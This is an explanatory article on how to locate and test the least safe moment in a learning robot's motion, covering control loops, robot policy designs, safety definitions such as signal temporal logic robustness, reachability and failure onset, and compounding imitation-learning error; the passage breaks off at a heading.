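# Finding the least safe moment in a learning robot's motion, and why the whole robot may have to be tested

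## How a learning robot acts and how it is tested

A learning robot senses its surroundings and moves under the control of software that its makers trained on examples or by trial and error, instead of writing every rule by hand. The trained part is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters. Robot arms, delivery robots, walking machines and automated cars now use such networks, and all of them can injure people or break things. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines physical safety as avoiding an unsafe subset of the physical states of the robot and its environment. Unsafe states include a car in contact with a pedestrian and an arm pressing too hard on the person beside it.

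An engineer who has to vouch for a learning robot wants to find the least safe moment of its motion, roughly the instant when it comes nearest to harm, and test the robot there. This is difficult because the motion comes from a loop in which sensors, networks, conventional controllers and the surroundings affect one another many times a second. How that loop works determines whether it is enough to test the parts separately or the whole robot must be tested.

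### One turn of the control cycle

*Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm at Stanford University that has to push a plug into a socket. One camera points at the table and another is mounted on the wrist, and each provides 15 images a second. A neural network uses the latest images to compute a small movement of the hand, given as three numbers for position and three for rotation.

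That displacement is not yet a motor command. A trajectory generator first draws a smooth path from the hand's present pose to the requested one, in steps of a millisecond. An impedance controller, which makes the arm behave like a damped spring, then follows the path by computing an acceleration:

a = a_des − k_p(x − x_des) − k_v(v − v_des)

Here x and v are the position and velocity of the hand, "des" marks the desired values on the path, and k_p and k_v are a stiffness and a damping that the engineers tune manually. A model of the arm's joints and masses converts the acceleration into a torque for each motor. The robot sends about 67 torque commands for each decision the network makes. As the arm moves, the plug touches the rim of the socket or slides past it, and the cameras record a scene that the robot has just changed.

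Robotics has a standard vocabulary for this. The *state* sₜ is everything physical that matters at time t, such as joint angles, speeds, the positions of objects and the contacts between them. The robot never has the state itself. It has an *observation* oₜ, and as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out, an image can give evidence of an object's shape while leaving its mass, its friction or its contact with the gripper uncertain. The *policy* π is the rule, here a neural network, that turns observations into an *action* aₜ, such as the displacement of the hand. In the simplest notation:

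oₜ = h(sₜ), aₜ = π(oₜ), sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ)

The function h represents the sensors; f represents the controller, the body and the physics of the surroundings; and wₜ represents disturbances, such as a slippery surface or a nudge from a passer-by. Many policies also use earlier observations. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The robot operates in *closed loop* because aₜ affects sₜ₊₁ and therefore the next observation. If an engineer plays recorded images to the same network, it still produces actions, but the loop is open because those actions don't affect the next image.

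Mobile robots also have a slow learned loop around a fast conventional one. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) describes a bicycle robot that drives, balances and jumps. Its policy sets joint targets 50 times a second, and controllers at the motors track them at 8,000 cycles a second on the physical robot. The same controllers ran at 200 cycles a second in the simulator where the policy learned.

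The fast loop can also change the policy's commands. On the arm in *Tune to Learn* (2026), a learned policy sets joint positions at 50 Hz, and the inner controller, running at 1,000 Hz, caps torque and limits how quickly it can rise. A log of the policy's outputs is therefore an incomplete record of what reached the motors.

### Three designs and where a tester can look inside

The older way to build the decision-making part is to divide it into modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a version for driving in which a perception module finds objects and estimates their positions and velocities, and a prediction module forecasts where they will go in the next several seconds. A planning module then chooses a path, which a control module turns into steering, throttle and braking. Any of these modules may contain a neural network. The design is modular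 because each part passes the next an output with an agreed meaning, such as a labelled box around a pedestrian.

A tester can open the log at any of these handovers, compare the box with the pedestrian's true position, and separately check whether the planner did the right thing given the box it received. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, counts this traceability among the design's main advantages. But a detector that passes on only a box and a label drops the rest of the scene, including cues the planner could have used. Errors also pass from one module to the next, so a planner that receives a misread traffic light may respond correctly to the reported signal and still choose the wrong action for the real one.

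A single end-to-end policy removes the handovers. ALVINN, a road-following network from 1989, took a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a laser range image of 8 by 32, passed them through 29 intermediate units and output the curvature of the turn to make. Today's driving networks are vastly larger but have the same basic structure, taking in sensor data and outputting steering and acceleration. A tester can record the inputs and outputs, but the steps between them produce long lists of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning, and Kapse notes that engineers often struggle to locate the source of an error there.

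The label "end-to-end" also covers a middle case, in which engineers keep recognisable perception, prediction and planning blocks but train them jointly, so that an error in the final output adjusts all of them at once. An engineer can still read a forecast from such a system. But training has shaped that forecast to serve the final output, so a forecast that looks wrong to a person may not make the driving worse.

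A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is an end-to-end policy that also takes an instruction in words. The model in *Rho* (2026), for example, interleaves images from several cameras with the text of the instruction, adds the robot's own state, and generates a *chunk*, a short block of future actions. Each action is a list of up to 32 numbers, which may stand for joint angles or hand positions, on one arm or several. The reason for using chunks is largely practical. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) explains that they let one slow pass through a large model cover many control steps.

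The robot does not have to execute the whole chunk. Gao and colleagues write H for the number of actions the model predicts and K for the number the robot executes before it requests a new chunk. For π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, H is 50. At 50 actions a second, K is 25, so half a second passes between one chunk and the next. During that time the fast controller keeps correcting the arm, but new camera images do not affect the plan unless something interrupts it. Gao and colleagues give the example of a model that takes 100 milliseconds to compute and a robot that acts every 20 milliseconds. The image behind the plan is 100 milliseconds old at the first action, 120 at the second and 580 at the twenty-fifth. By then, a hand moving at half a metre per second has travelled 29 centimetres since the camera took the image.

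A tester can inspect the chunk, which lists the robot's intended motions before it makes them. Software can check this list against joint limits or a map of obstacles, but the list cannot show whether the grip will hold. A tester can also inspect the join between chunks. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes a synchronous arrangement in which prediction and movement alternate. Many systems let the two overlap to avoid pauses, and then have to join two plans based on different images. There is little to inspect inside the model because, according to Sinha and colleagues, VLAs replace module boundaries specified by engineers with representations that emerge from training. Sinha and colleagues also warn that in designs that keep a high-level planner above a low-level controller, mismatches of representation or timing between the layers can cause unsafe behaviour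 that neither layer would produce alone.

### Learning without a written specification

In *imitation learning* the policy copies people. Parés-Morlans and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations of each task, in which an operator steered the arm with a hand-held device and felt the contact forces through it. The recordings yield pairs of observations and actions, and training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs are close, on average, to the operator's actions. This can work poorly when operators act differently in the same situation. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that minimises squared error will tend towards the mean of the two paths, which leads into the obstacle. Several current designs, including VLAs, avoid this by sampling one plausible chunk from a learned distribution instead of predicting an average.

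*Reinforcement learning* needs no demonstrations. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and after each step receives a number rₜ, the reward. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the expected sum of rewards over a run, often with later rewards discounted. Engineers write the reward function, which typically adds points for progress towards the goal and subtracts points for collisions. The two methods can also be combined. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common sequence for driving networks, in which the network first learns to drive competently by imitating human drivers, then trains with reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous situations, with rewards for wider safety margins and smoother motion.

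Neither method produces a specification, meaning a written statement of what the software must output for each input. A programmer who writes a sorting routine can state exactly what a correct result is and check the code against it. Demonstrations are only examples, and a reward is a trade-off in which a large enough bonus for speed can outweigh a small risk of collision. Nobody can write down the correct hand displacement for every pair of camera images. The textbook chapter *Safety* concludes that machine-learned models have no meaningful functional specification, and that engineers may be unable even to say what it means for such a model to be correct.

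Partial requirements exist, such as robustness, defined in the chapter as f(x) = f(x′) for all inputs x and x′ with d(x, x′) < ε. This means that inputs that differ by less than a small distance ε should give the same prediction. Checking for robustness catches a sign detector that changes its answer when the picture blurs slightly, but not one that gives the same wrong answer for every blurred version.

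Engineers can write clearer requirements for the robot than for the network. For example, "the arm never touches a person with more than a given force" means that a trajectory's state sₜ must stay outside the unsafe set at every t. Checking this requires knowing how the controller, the body and the surroundings responded to the network's output.

### Testing a part and testing the robot

A *component-level test* examines one part alone, usually on recorded data. For a pedestrian detector, the tester counts how many of the labelled pedestrians it finds. For a policy, the tester feeds it images from held-out demonstrations and measures how far its actions are from the operator's. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but a recording can't show what would have happened after a different action, so the tester can't tell from the score alone how well the robot will perform.

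A *system-level test* lets the assembled robot act in closed loop. It can take place in a simulator, at a test site or laboratory, or in operation. A simulator is easy to reset and a crash in it hurts nobody, but the result depends on how the simulator models friction, contact and camera images. At a test site or in a laboratory the physics is real, but somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt. In operation the robot meets conditions that nobody arranged. According to *Safety*, developers of automated vehicles usually move from simulation to closed tracks and then to public roads with a human driver ready to take over. Runs in which the human takes over are evidence about the robot and its supervisor together, so they should be counted separately from unaided runs.

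Where a test takes place does not determine what kind of test it is. Car makers sometimes run a new driving network in "shadow mode", in which a person drives in real traffic while the network computes what it would have done. The car never carries out the network's actions, so this is still an open-loop test of a component.

### Failing at a task and causing harm

Most robot benchmarks count completed tasks. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, reports the share of attempts that reach the goal. CALVIN gives a simulated arm five instructions in a row and counts how many it completes. Parés-Morlans and colleagues call an attempt successful if the arm finishes within 60 seconds. By that rule, an attempt counts as one failure whether the arm stops harmlessly short of the socket or bends the pins.

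A robot can do damage even when it succeeds at its task. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up a bag of chips but grips it so hard that it crushes the contents. Some test suites do check for unsafe behavior. For example, safe-control-gym, which uses simulated carts and small drones, counts violations of stated limits as well as measuring tracking accuracy. Sinha and colleagues ask for measures that grade failures by severity, which a success rate cannot do.

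Safety engineering distinguishes between accidents, hazards and reliability. An *accident* is an unplanned event that causes harm. A *hazard* is a condition of the system in which an accident can happen but need not. The chapter *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that goes too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. *Reliability* is how consistently a part does its job, and a more reliable part does not always make the system safer. In an example the chapter takes from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst the pressure is higher and the explosion worse, so a relief valve may protect people better than a stronger tank.

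Suppose an arm is carrying a full cup to a shelf and the cup tips over in the sixth second. The log shows that the fingers closed slightly off-centre in the third second, based on an image that was half a second old, and that the wrist turned sharply in the fifth second to clear an edge. Gao and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a gripper closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable or the execution late, and the missed grasp alone does not show which. For the tipped cup, an engineer could retrain the policy on better grasps, have the robot take a new image sooner, or limit the speed of the wrist. To test the repair, she could run the images from the third second through the network, start a simulation at the fifth second, or have the whole arm carry full cups from the beginning.

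She faces the same problem when a delivery robot runs into someone. *Safety* lists possible causes that include a misjudged speed for the conditions, a missed detection, a bug in the speed controller and faulty brakes, and adds that several mistakes often combine. If the detector lost the pedestrian two seconds before the impact, and the robot had been going too fast for ten seconds, she has to decide which mistake to correct and how many seconds before the impact the next test should begin.

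## What "the least safe moment" can mean

The definition of the least safe moment determines how far back from an impact an engineer should look. Researchers use at least five definitions, which can give times two seconds apart for the same run. All five can be worked out by hand in the simple case of a robot that has to stop for an obstacle.

The robot drives at 2 m/s towards a box 6 m away. Its controller commands full braking when the detector reports an obstacle within 2 m. The brakes take 0.3 s to respond and then slow the robot at 2 m/s². The robot travels 0.6 m before it starts to slow and another v²/2b = 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m while braking, where v is its speed and b its deceleration. It needs 1.6 m in total to stop. When everything works, the brake command goes out at 2.0 s and the robot comes to rest at 3.3 s, 0.4 m short of the box.

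Now suppose the detector loses the box at 1.0 s, with 4 m to go. In one run it never finds the box again, and the robot hits it at 3.0 s at full speed. In another run it finds the box at 2.0 s, just when the controller needs it, and the robot stops 0.4 m short as usual.

### The smallest safety margin

A safety margin m is the distance between a measured quantity and its limit. Here it is the clearance c, which is 6 − 2t metres while the robot drives at a constant speed. The simplest definition picks the time at which the margin is smallest:

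t_margin = the t that minimises m(sₜ)

In the crash, the clearance is smallest at 3.0 s, when it reaches zero. The Stanford AI Lab, in an overview of methods for testing autonomous systems, calls this kind of measure the miss distance and gives the closest approach of two aircraft as an example. An observer can measure it without access to the robot's software, and can also use it to grade runs that end well. For example, the smallest clearance is 0.4 m in the run where the detector recovers.

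If the robot collides with something, though, the definition always selects the moment of impact, when it is too late to do anything. Clearance also doesn't account for speed, so a robot parked 0.4 m from the box has the same margin as one passing that point at 2 m/s.

### Requirements in signal temporal logic

Most safety requirements involve deadlines and more than one quantity. Engineers often write them in *signal temporal logic*, or STL, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its smallest statements are inequalities of the form h(sₜ) ≥ 0. Larger ones combine these with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators for time. G_[a,b] means "always, from a to b seconds from now", F_[a,b] means "at least once" in that interval, and U_[a,b] means that one condition holds until another becomes true. The requirement that the robot stay at least 0.2 m from the box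 for the first four seconds is:

φ = G_[0,4] (c ≥ 0.2)

A run either satisfies φ or violates it. STL also gives the run a number, the *robustness value* ρ. As Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017), in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain, the sign of ρ shows whether the requirement holds and its size shows by how much. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the standard rules, which in slightly simplified notation are:

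- ρ(h ≥ 0) = h(sₜ)
- ρ(not φ) = −ρ(φ)
- ρ(φ₁ and φ₂) = min(ρ(φ₁), ρ(φ₂))
- ρ(φ₁ or φ₂) = max(ρ(φ₁), ρ(φ₂))
- ρ(F_[a,b] φ) = the largest value of ρ(φ) in the interval
- ρ(G_[a,b] φ) = the smallest value of ρ(φ) in the interval

The last rule follows from the rule for "and". "Always keep clear" means clear at 0.0 s and at 0.1 s and at every other instant, so the lowest score at any instant is the score for all four seconds. The crash scores 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and the run in which the detector recovers scores 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2. An average would hide the collision, because the mean clearance over the three seconds before impact is a comfortable 3 m.

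Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also compute which instant determines the score, taking the earliest if there is a tie. Both runs need this tie-break because each robot ends up standing still. The resulting instant is 3.0 s for the crash, assuming the robot stays against the box, and 3.3 s for the safe stop.

The score depends on the interval as much as on the limit. In one requirement that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues test, a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. One run peaks at 119.6 in that time and scores about +0.4, although the car passes 120 shortly afterwards. If the engineer had written φ to cover only 2.5 seconds, the robot that later crashed would have scored +0.8.

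Even the "worst instant" of a single formula can be ambiguous when one time operator is nested inside another. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give an example in which, for every moment in the first ten seconds, a signal must be non-negative at some point between one and three seconds later. For the signal they plot, this requirement comes closest to failing at 2 s, but the signal value that sets the score occurs at 3 s. They report the later time because lowering the signal there lowers the score.

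A minimum also doesn't measure how long a robot stays near its limit. A robot that comes near its limit briefly gets the same score as one that stays equally close for a minute. Some researchers replace the minimum and maximum with smoother functions that depend on more of the run. The score then no longer comes from a single instant, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note that their calculation of the worst time would need rethinking.

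### Metres against newtons

The minimum causes another difficulty when a requirement combines quantities with different units. Suppose the robot also holds a carton in a gripper, and the grip force f must not exceed 50 newtons:

φ = G_[0,4] (c ≥ 0.2 and f ≤ 50)

The robustness value is then the smallest value that either c − 0.2 or 50 − f takes during the run. In the run that ends safely, suppose the force peaks at 45 N at 2.3 s, when the brakes take hold, so the smallest force margin is 5 N. The clearance margin is smallest at 3.3 s, where it is 0.2 m. Since 0.2 is less than 5, the least safe moment is 3.3 s. If the engineer records clearance in centimetres for the same motion, the smallest clearance margin becomes 20, which is more than 5, so the least safe moment moves to 2.3 s.

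Converting the margins to percentages doesn't settle which moment is least safe either, because the answer depends on what each margin is divided by. Dividing each margin by its own limit gives 100% for clearance and 10% for force, which makes 2.3 s the least safe moment. Dividing each by the largest value the quantity reaches in the run gives about 3% for clearance and 11% for force, which makes it 3.3 s.

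In the literature this is the *scale problem*. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) illustrates it with the requirement that a car must be going faster than 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The robustness value is the smallest value over time of

max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20)

At 3,000 revolutions the engine term is 1,000, so no speed a car could reach would change the score at that instant. A search that follows the score gets no information about speed there.

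The choice of units can change the size of the score and which instant sets it, but it cannot turn a pass into a failure, because multiplying a margin by a positive constant never changes its sign. Comparing a distance margin with a force margin properly requires knowing how much harm a lost centimetre does compared with an extra newton. Without a defensible answer, it is better to report the worst instant for each requirement separately.

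### The probability of failure from here on

Another way to find the least safe moment is to look for the highest probability that the run will end in failure, given the present state and the robot's own policy:

p(t) = Pr(the run ends in failure | sₜ, π)

For the braking robot, this depends on the detector. Suppose that at each 0.1 s step the detector has a 10% chance of finding the box again, independently of earlier steps, and then keeps track of it. A brake command can prevent the collision only up to 2.2 s, when the box is 1.6 m away. At 1.0 s the detector has 12 chances left, so the probability of failure is 0.9¹², or about 28%. The probability rises to 48% at 1.5 s and 90% at 2.1 s. If the detector still hasn't found the box at 2.2 s, the probability is 100% and stays there until the impact.

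The maximum therefore covers all of the last 0.8 seconds and is of little use for finding a single moment. The increases are more useful, because the probability is close to zero while the box is detectable and then jumps to 28% at 1.0 s.

This figure depends on the whole robot. At 1 m/s the robot needs only 0.55 m to stop, so the last useful brake command comes at 5.45 s. If the same detector, with the same fault, loses the box at 1.0 s, it has 44 chances to find it again before then, and the probability of failure is about 1%.

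If the recovery rate were 5% instead of 10%, the crash probability at 1.0 s would be 54%. The figure also assumes that each chance to recover is independent. If the detector misses the box because of glare that lasts for the whole approach, it has no real chance of recovering, and the robot is certain to crash from 1.0 s.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) estimate such probabilities for simulated robot arms controlled by VLAs. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps, restarted from each saved point several times with small random changes to the arm's movements, and counted how often the arm still completed its task. They estimated the probability of failure as one minus the share of restarts that succeeded. They made four restarts at first and sixteen where the result was close to the threshold of interest. Because a few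 successes could be luck, they replaced that share with a cautious lower estimate. The study took 128,340 restarts. A laboratory with a real arm cannot restore friction, contacts and object positions exactly, so this method belongs in a simulator.

### The point of no return

The point of no return is the last moment at which some available action could still prevent the failure. Engineers locate it with *reachability analysis*, which works out the states a system can or cannot avoid. Let m be the signed distance to the unsafe set, so that m ≤ 0 means failure. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, give the standard definition, which in the notation used here is:

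V(s) = inf_w sup_a min_τ m(s_τ)

Read from right to left, the formula for V starts with the smallest margin over the rest of the run, up to some time limit. The robot's actions a are chosen to maximize this margin, and the disturbances w to minimize it. The disturbances can depend on what the robot has done so far, but not on what it will do. If V is positive, the robot can stay safe under any disturbances within their limits.

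The states with V ≤ 0 form the *backward reachable tube*. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) describes them as states from which the robot will fail even with the best control, and *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) adds the condition that disturbances are at their worst. A run passes the point of no return when it enters the tube.

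For the braking robot, before it brakes and with no disturbances:

V = c − 0.3v − v²/4 = (6 − 2t) − 1.6 = 4.4 − 2t

This reaches zero at 2.2 s. When the detector fails at 1.0 s, V is still 2.4 m, so the robot physically has plenty of room, but it will crash unless something makes it brake.

The point of no return depends on the assumed floor and brakes. On a slippery floor that halves the deceleration, the robot needs 2.6 m to stop and has to command its brakes by 1.7 s. With brakes twice as strong as the original ones, it could wait until 2.45 s to do so. In the original case, a brake command at 2.5 s is too late to prevent the collision, but it still reduces the speed at impact from 2 m/s to about 1.5 m/s.

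The least safe moment also depends on whose actions count. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) computes the tube for one given policy instead of the best possible control. In the run where the detector never recovers, the robot's own policy makes the crash inevitable from 1.0 s, but a person with a stop button could prevent it until 2.2 s. Both times are correct but measure different things, so a test report should state which one it gives.

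The standard calculation also assumes that the robot knows its state exactly. Paudel and Borquez explain why applying the result to an estimate is unsafe. The true state may already be past the boundary when the estimate reaches it, and the error keeps changing as new measurements arrive. Suppose the braking robot has a backup system that brakes only at the boundary, when it estimates that the box is 1.6 m away. If the box is really 0.3 m closer, the brake command comes 0.15 s too late and the robot hits the box at about 1.1 m/s.

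Paudel and Borquez therefore include the estimate and its uncertainty in the state, and enlarge the unsafe set as the uncertainty grows. In their simulations, which include a small car and a drone, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when the standard method treated the estimate as exact. Their guarantee limits the probability of failure at each instant, not over a whole run. They also assume that the true value follows a normal distribution around the estimate. That assumption can describe a tracker that keeps the box in the scene with growing uncertainty about its position, but not a detector that drops the box from the scene.

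Computing V on a grid quickly becomes expensive, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. Five variables with 100 values each already need ten billion points. Paudel and Borquez use a neural network to approximate V instead. For an arm that handles loose objects, testers can also estimate the point of no return from restarts. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues define a *recoverability horizon* as the latest saved point from which at least one available intervention succeeds with probability τ or more:

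H = max{t : max_a Pr(success | sₜ, a) ≥ τ}

They mostly set τ to 0.5 and compared two interventions. One let the policy continue. The other ran a fixed recovery script, in which the arm paused, put down and released whatever it held, and drew back before the policy resumed. Of 66 failed runs of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the two VLAs they tested, only 14 had any recoverable point if the policy continued. With the script also available, 34 did. So whether a state is recoverable depends on which interventions are available. But on a deliberately weakened version of the same policy, the script cut the number of failures with a recoverable point from 51 to 41 out of 87.

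For the braking robot, recovery gets steadily harder as the box gets closer, but this is not always true of manipulation. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues checked 20 failures more closely and found that in 8 of them the chance of success with the script did not fall steadily, so an arm may pass through a hopeless state and later reach a better one. All the failures in their study were timeouts in a simulator, so the horizons show when an arm could no longer finish its task, which may be well before or after it could no longer avoid harm.

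### Critical states

Reinforcement learning has its own measure of an important moment. Q^π(s, a) is the total reward a robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy π afterwards. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, call a state critical if this expected reward varies a great deal between actions:

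importance(s) = Var_a[Q^π(s, a)]

The formula measures how much the choice of an action reduces uncertainty about the final reward. It takes the variance of the reward from state s and subtracts the average variance that remains once the action is known, which leaves the variance of the expected reward across actions. Every action gets equal weight, and the top 10% of states are labeled critical. In a maze of 121 cells with a column of cliffs down the middle and a single gap, the gap scored as the most critical cell.

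The braking robot can either brake to a standstill or drive on for one step and then follow its policy. The reward is 1 for a safe stop and 0 for a collision. Until 2.2 s, braking gives a reward of 1 and driving on gives 1 − p(t) on average, so the variance between the two actions' expected rewards is p(t)²/4. This variance rises from 0.02 at 1.0 s to 0.20 at 2.1 s and 0.25 at 2.2 s, then drops to zero because both actions end in a collision. In this example, the most critical state is also the point of no return.

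The moment when the choice of action matters most is often not the most dangerous one. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) discuss measuring how critical a state is by subtracting the average Q-value from the best one. They describe a car following another at a proper distance, with cars on both sides. Keeping a constant speed is much better than any alternative, so the state counts as critical although nothing dangerous is happening. When a collision is imminent and every action is equally bad, the state does not count as critical. They used this measure to guide a search for failures of a simulated highway driver, and found only slightly more unsafe behaviour than with a simple distance measure.

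Which moment looks least safe also depends on what the Q-function takes as input. If it uses the robot's own detections, the box is missing from them, and braking and driving on look equally safe at 2.2 s. A tester would need a Q-function that uses the true state from a simulator. If the policy was trained only by imitation, she would have to train the Q-function separately, because imitation learning doesn't produce one.

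### The onset of a failure

The failure onset is the beginning of what went wrong. Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *ProTracer*, define it as the earliest deviation after which a run never returns to a successful course:

t_onset = min{t : the run is off course at every t′ ≥ t}

The onset of failure exists only for runs that end in failure. If an arm misses an object, tries again and succeeds, the missed grasp is part of a successful run, so it is not an onset. In the braking example, the onset of the crash is at 1.0 s, when the detector loses the box. The other run has the same fault at the same time but no onset, because it does not end in a crash.

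The onset's timing can depend on what the engineer can see. Between 1.0 s and 2.0 s the robot moves exactly as it would with a working detector, so a video shows nothing wrong until the robot fails to brake at 2.0 s. Only the detector's log shows the earlier time. Dong and colleagues describe a similar real case in which a gripper opened too early at 13.7 s. The scene still looked normal then, and the resulting spill became visible at 16.4 s.

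They recognise three kinds of deviation. The robot may move on even though its last action failed, as when it carries an empty gripper to the shelf. It may do something that does not fit the task, such as putting the object in the wrong place. Or it may stay at one stage for too long without progress. In that case, the onset is the moment a time limit expires, so it depends on the limit chosen.

The repair doesn't have to target the onset of the failure. The crash began with a fault in the detector, but halving the robot's speed would have reduced the probability of failure after that fault from 28% to about 1%.

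### Stopping, repairing and certifying

The table gives the time that each definition selects in the two runs.

| Definition | Detector never recovers | Detector recovers at 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | 3.0 s, at contact | 3.3 s, with 0.4 m left |
| Highest probability of failure | 100% from 2.2 s | 73% at 1.9 s |
| Point of no return | 2.2 s | never reached |
| Most critical state | 2.2 s | 1.9 s |
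| Failure onset | 1.0 s | none |

To *stop* a robot in time, a monitor needs the probability of failure and the time left before the point of no return. The smallest margin comes too late to help. The onset doesn't help while the robot is moving either, because at 1.5 s the two runs are identical and nobody can know yet which of them will turn out to have an onset.

The monitor also has to take into account the downside of stopping. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated that even a detector that flagged every failing run at its first step could interrupt only 2.0 to 3.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. Above that rate, the unnecessary restarts would outweigh the savings from early stops. They counted only time and resets, but where a failure means an injury, many more false alarms are worth accepting. *PREFAIL*, a 2026 study of robots that carry objects resting loosely on a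 tray-like support, addresses the timing of stops. Its dataset marks the latest time for intervention in risky movements, so a tester can check whether a warning would have come soon enough.

To *repair* the robot, the engineer should start from the onset, because later events may only be consequences of it. Critical states are useful too, because they show where a different action would have made the most difference. The onset can also be a fixed starting point for testing remedies. In *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), which tests a recovery method for VLAs, a person marks the first clear deviation and the robot begins its recovery there, so the errors of an automatic detector don't affect the results.

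To *certify* the robot, an assessor needs a measure that, unlike the onset of failure, also applies to runs without a failure. The robustness value is suitable. Its sign shows whether a run failed, regardless of units, and its size identifies near misses, which search programs use to find worse runs. But a small margin in one run doesn't show how often such runs occur. The Stanford AI Lab treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate goals. To decide whether the robot is safe enough, an assessor needs the probability of failure across the conditions in which the robot will work.

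Reachability can in principle do more, because a positive V at the start covers every disturbance in the model without any sampling. But a positive V shows only that a safe course of action exists, so the assessor still has to show that the robot's policy will take it. For example, V was 4.4 m at the start of the run that ended in the crash.

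## How feedback spreads a failure over time

The braking robot crashed because its detector lost the box at 1.0 s, so an engineer can name a time and a faulty part. Many failures of learned policies have no such moment. Suppose an arm carries a cup past a glass jar with 1 cm to spare, and each action moves the hand 0.1 mm too far toward the jar. If nothing corrects the errors, the cup touches the jar after 100 actions. Making any one of those actions perfect would only delay the contact by a step. The failure onset depends on how far the hand may stray before the engineer calls it off course, and the action at that moment is no worse than the others.

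The loop can also shrink or enlarge an error after the policy has made it. Let eₜ be the hand's distance from its intended path and d the new error that each action adds:

eₜ₊₁ = g·eₜ + d

The factor g is the number by which the feedback loop multiplies the existing deviation at each action. Each action also adds a new error d, which is 0.1 mm in all of the following cases. In the cup example, g is 1 and the errors add up. If the loop removes a tenth of the deviation at each action, g is 0.9 and the hand never strays more than d/(1 − g) = 1 mm. If the loop enlarges the deviation by 5% at each action, g is 1.05 and the cup reaches the jar after 37 actions. With no jar in the way, the hand would be 26 cm off course after 100 actions.

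In imitation learning, small deviations can grow. Operators mostly keep the hand near a good path, so their recordings contain few examples of other positions. A small error takes the hand to a position the operators seldom visited, where the cameras record a view unlike most of the training data. The policy's next action is then more likely to be wrong, which can take the hand further away. Researchers call this a shift of the state distribution, because the policy's actions lead it to states that are rare in its training data.

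Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, tested how unfamiliar object positions affect policies on ALOHA, a two-armed robot. ACT, a policy that learns one task from demonstrations, cleaned a dish in 86% of attempts when the objects lay where they had in training, but in 36% when the testers placed them at random. The VLA π0's success rate fell by only about two percentage points. Because the testers moved the objects, the experiment shows how sensitive a policy is to unfamiliar states, not how often the policy's own errors lead to them.

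### From Tε to T²ε

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how costly this process can become. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their theorem as:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the expected total cost of a run of T steps under the learned policy, and J(π*) is the operator's expected total cost over the same number of steps. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the operator, averaged over the states that the operator visits. The theorem assumes nothing about how the policy behaves in other states, so it has to cover the worst case.

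With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 10. If each mistake affected only the step in which it happened, the extra cost would be at most Tε = 0.1.

The number of steps is squared because a longer run has both more chances to make a mistake and more steps that a mistake can spoil. Suppose a policy never recovers from its first mistake and incurs the full cost of 1 at each step from then on. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, and a run with a mistake has about 51 spoiled steps on average. The expected cost is therefore 4.9, about half the bound. Ross and colleagues also cite a formula for a sequence-prediction problem in which each output becomes the next input. With the same numbers, it gives 4.7 expected mistakes.

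In many tasks, a mistake does less damage. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states the learned policy visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the operator takes over straight afterwards. If the operator could always repair the damage at a cost of 3, the extra cost would be at most 0.3. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as 100, and the bound on the extra cost is again 10.

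Measuring this second ε requires running the policy, so the operator's recordings are not enough. In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' training method, the policy runs, the expert supplies the right action for each state it reached, and the policy trains again on all the data collected so far.

The theorem's cost may measure only disagreement with the operator, which doesn't always mean danger, since a hand can stray far from the demonstrated path without coming near anybody. T counts decisions rather than seconds, so a policy that chooses a new action 50 times a second makes 100 decisions in 2 seconds, while one that plans every half second takes 50 seconds.

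### Continuous actions

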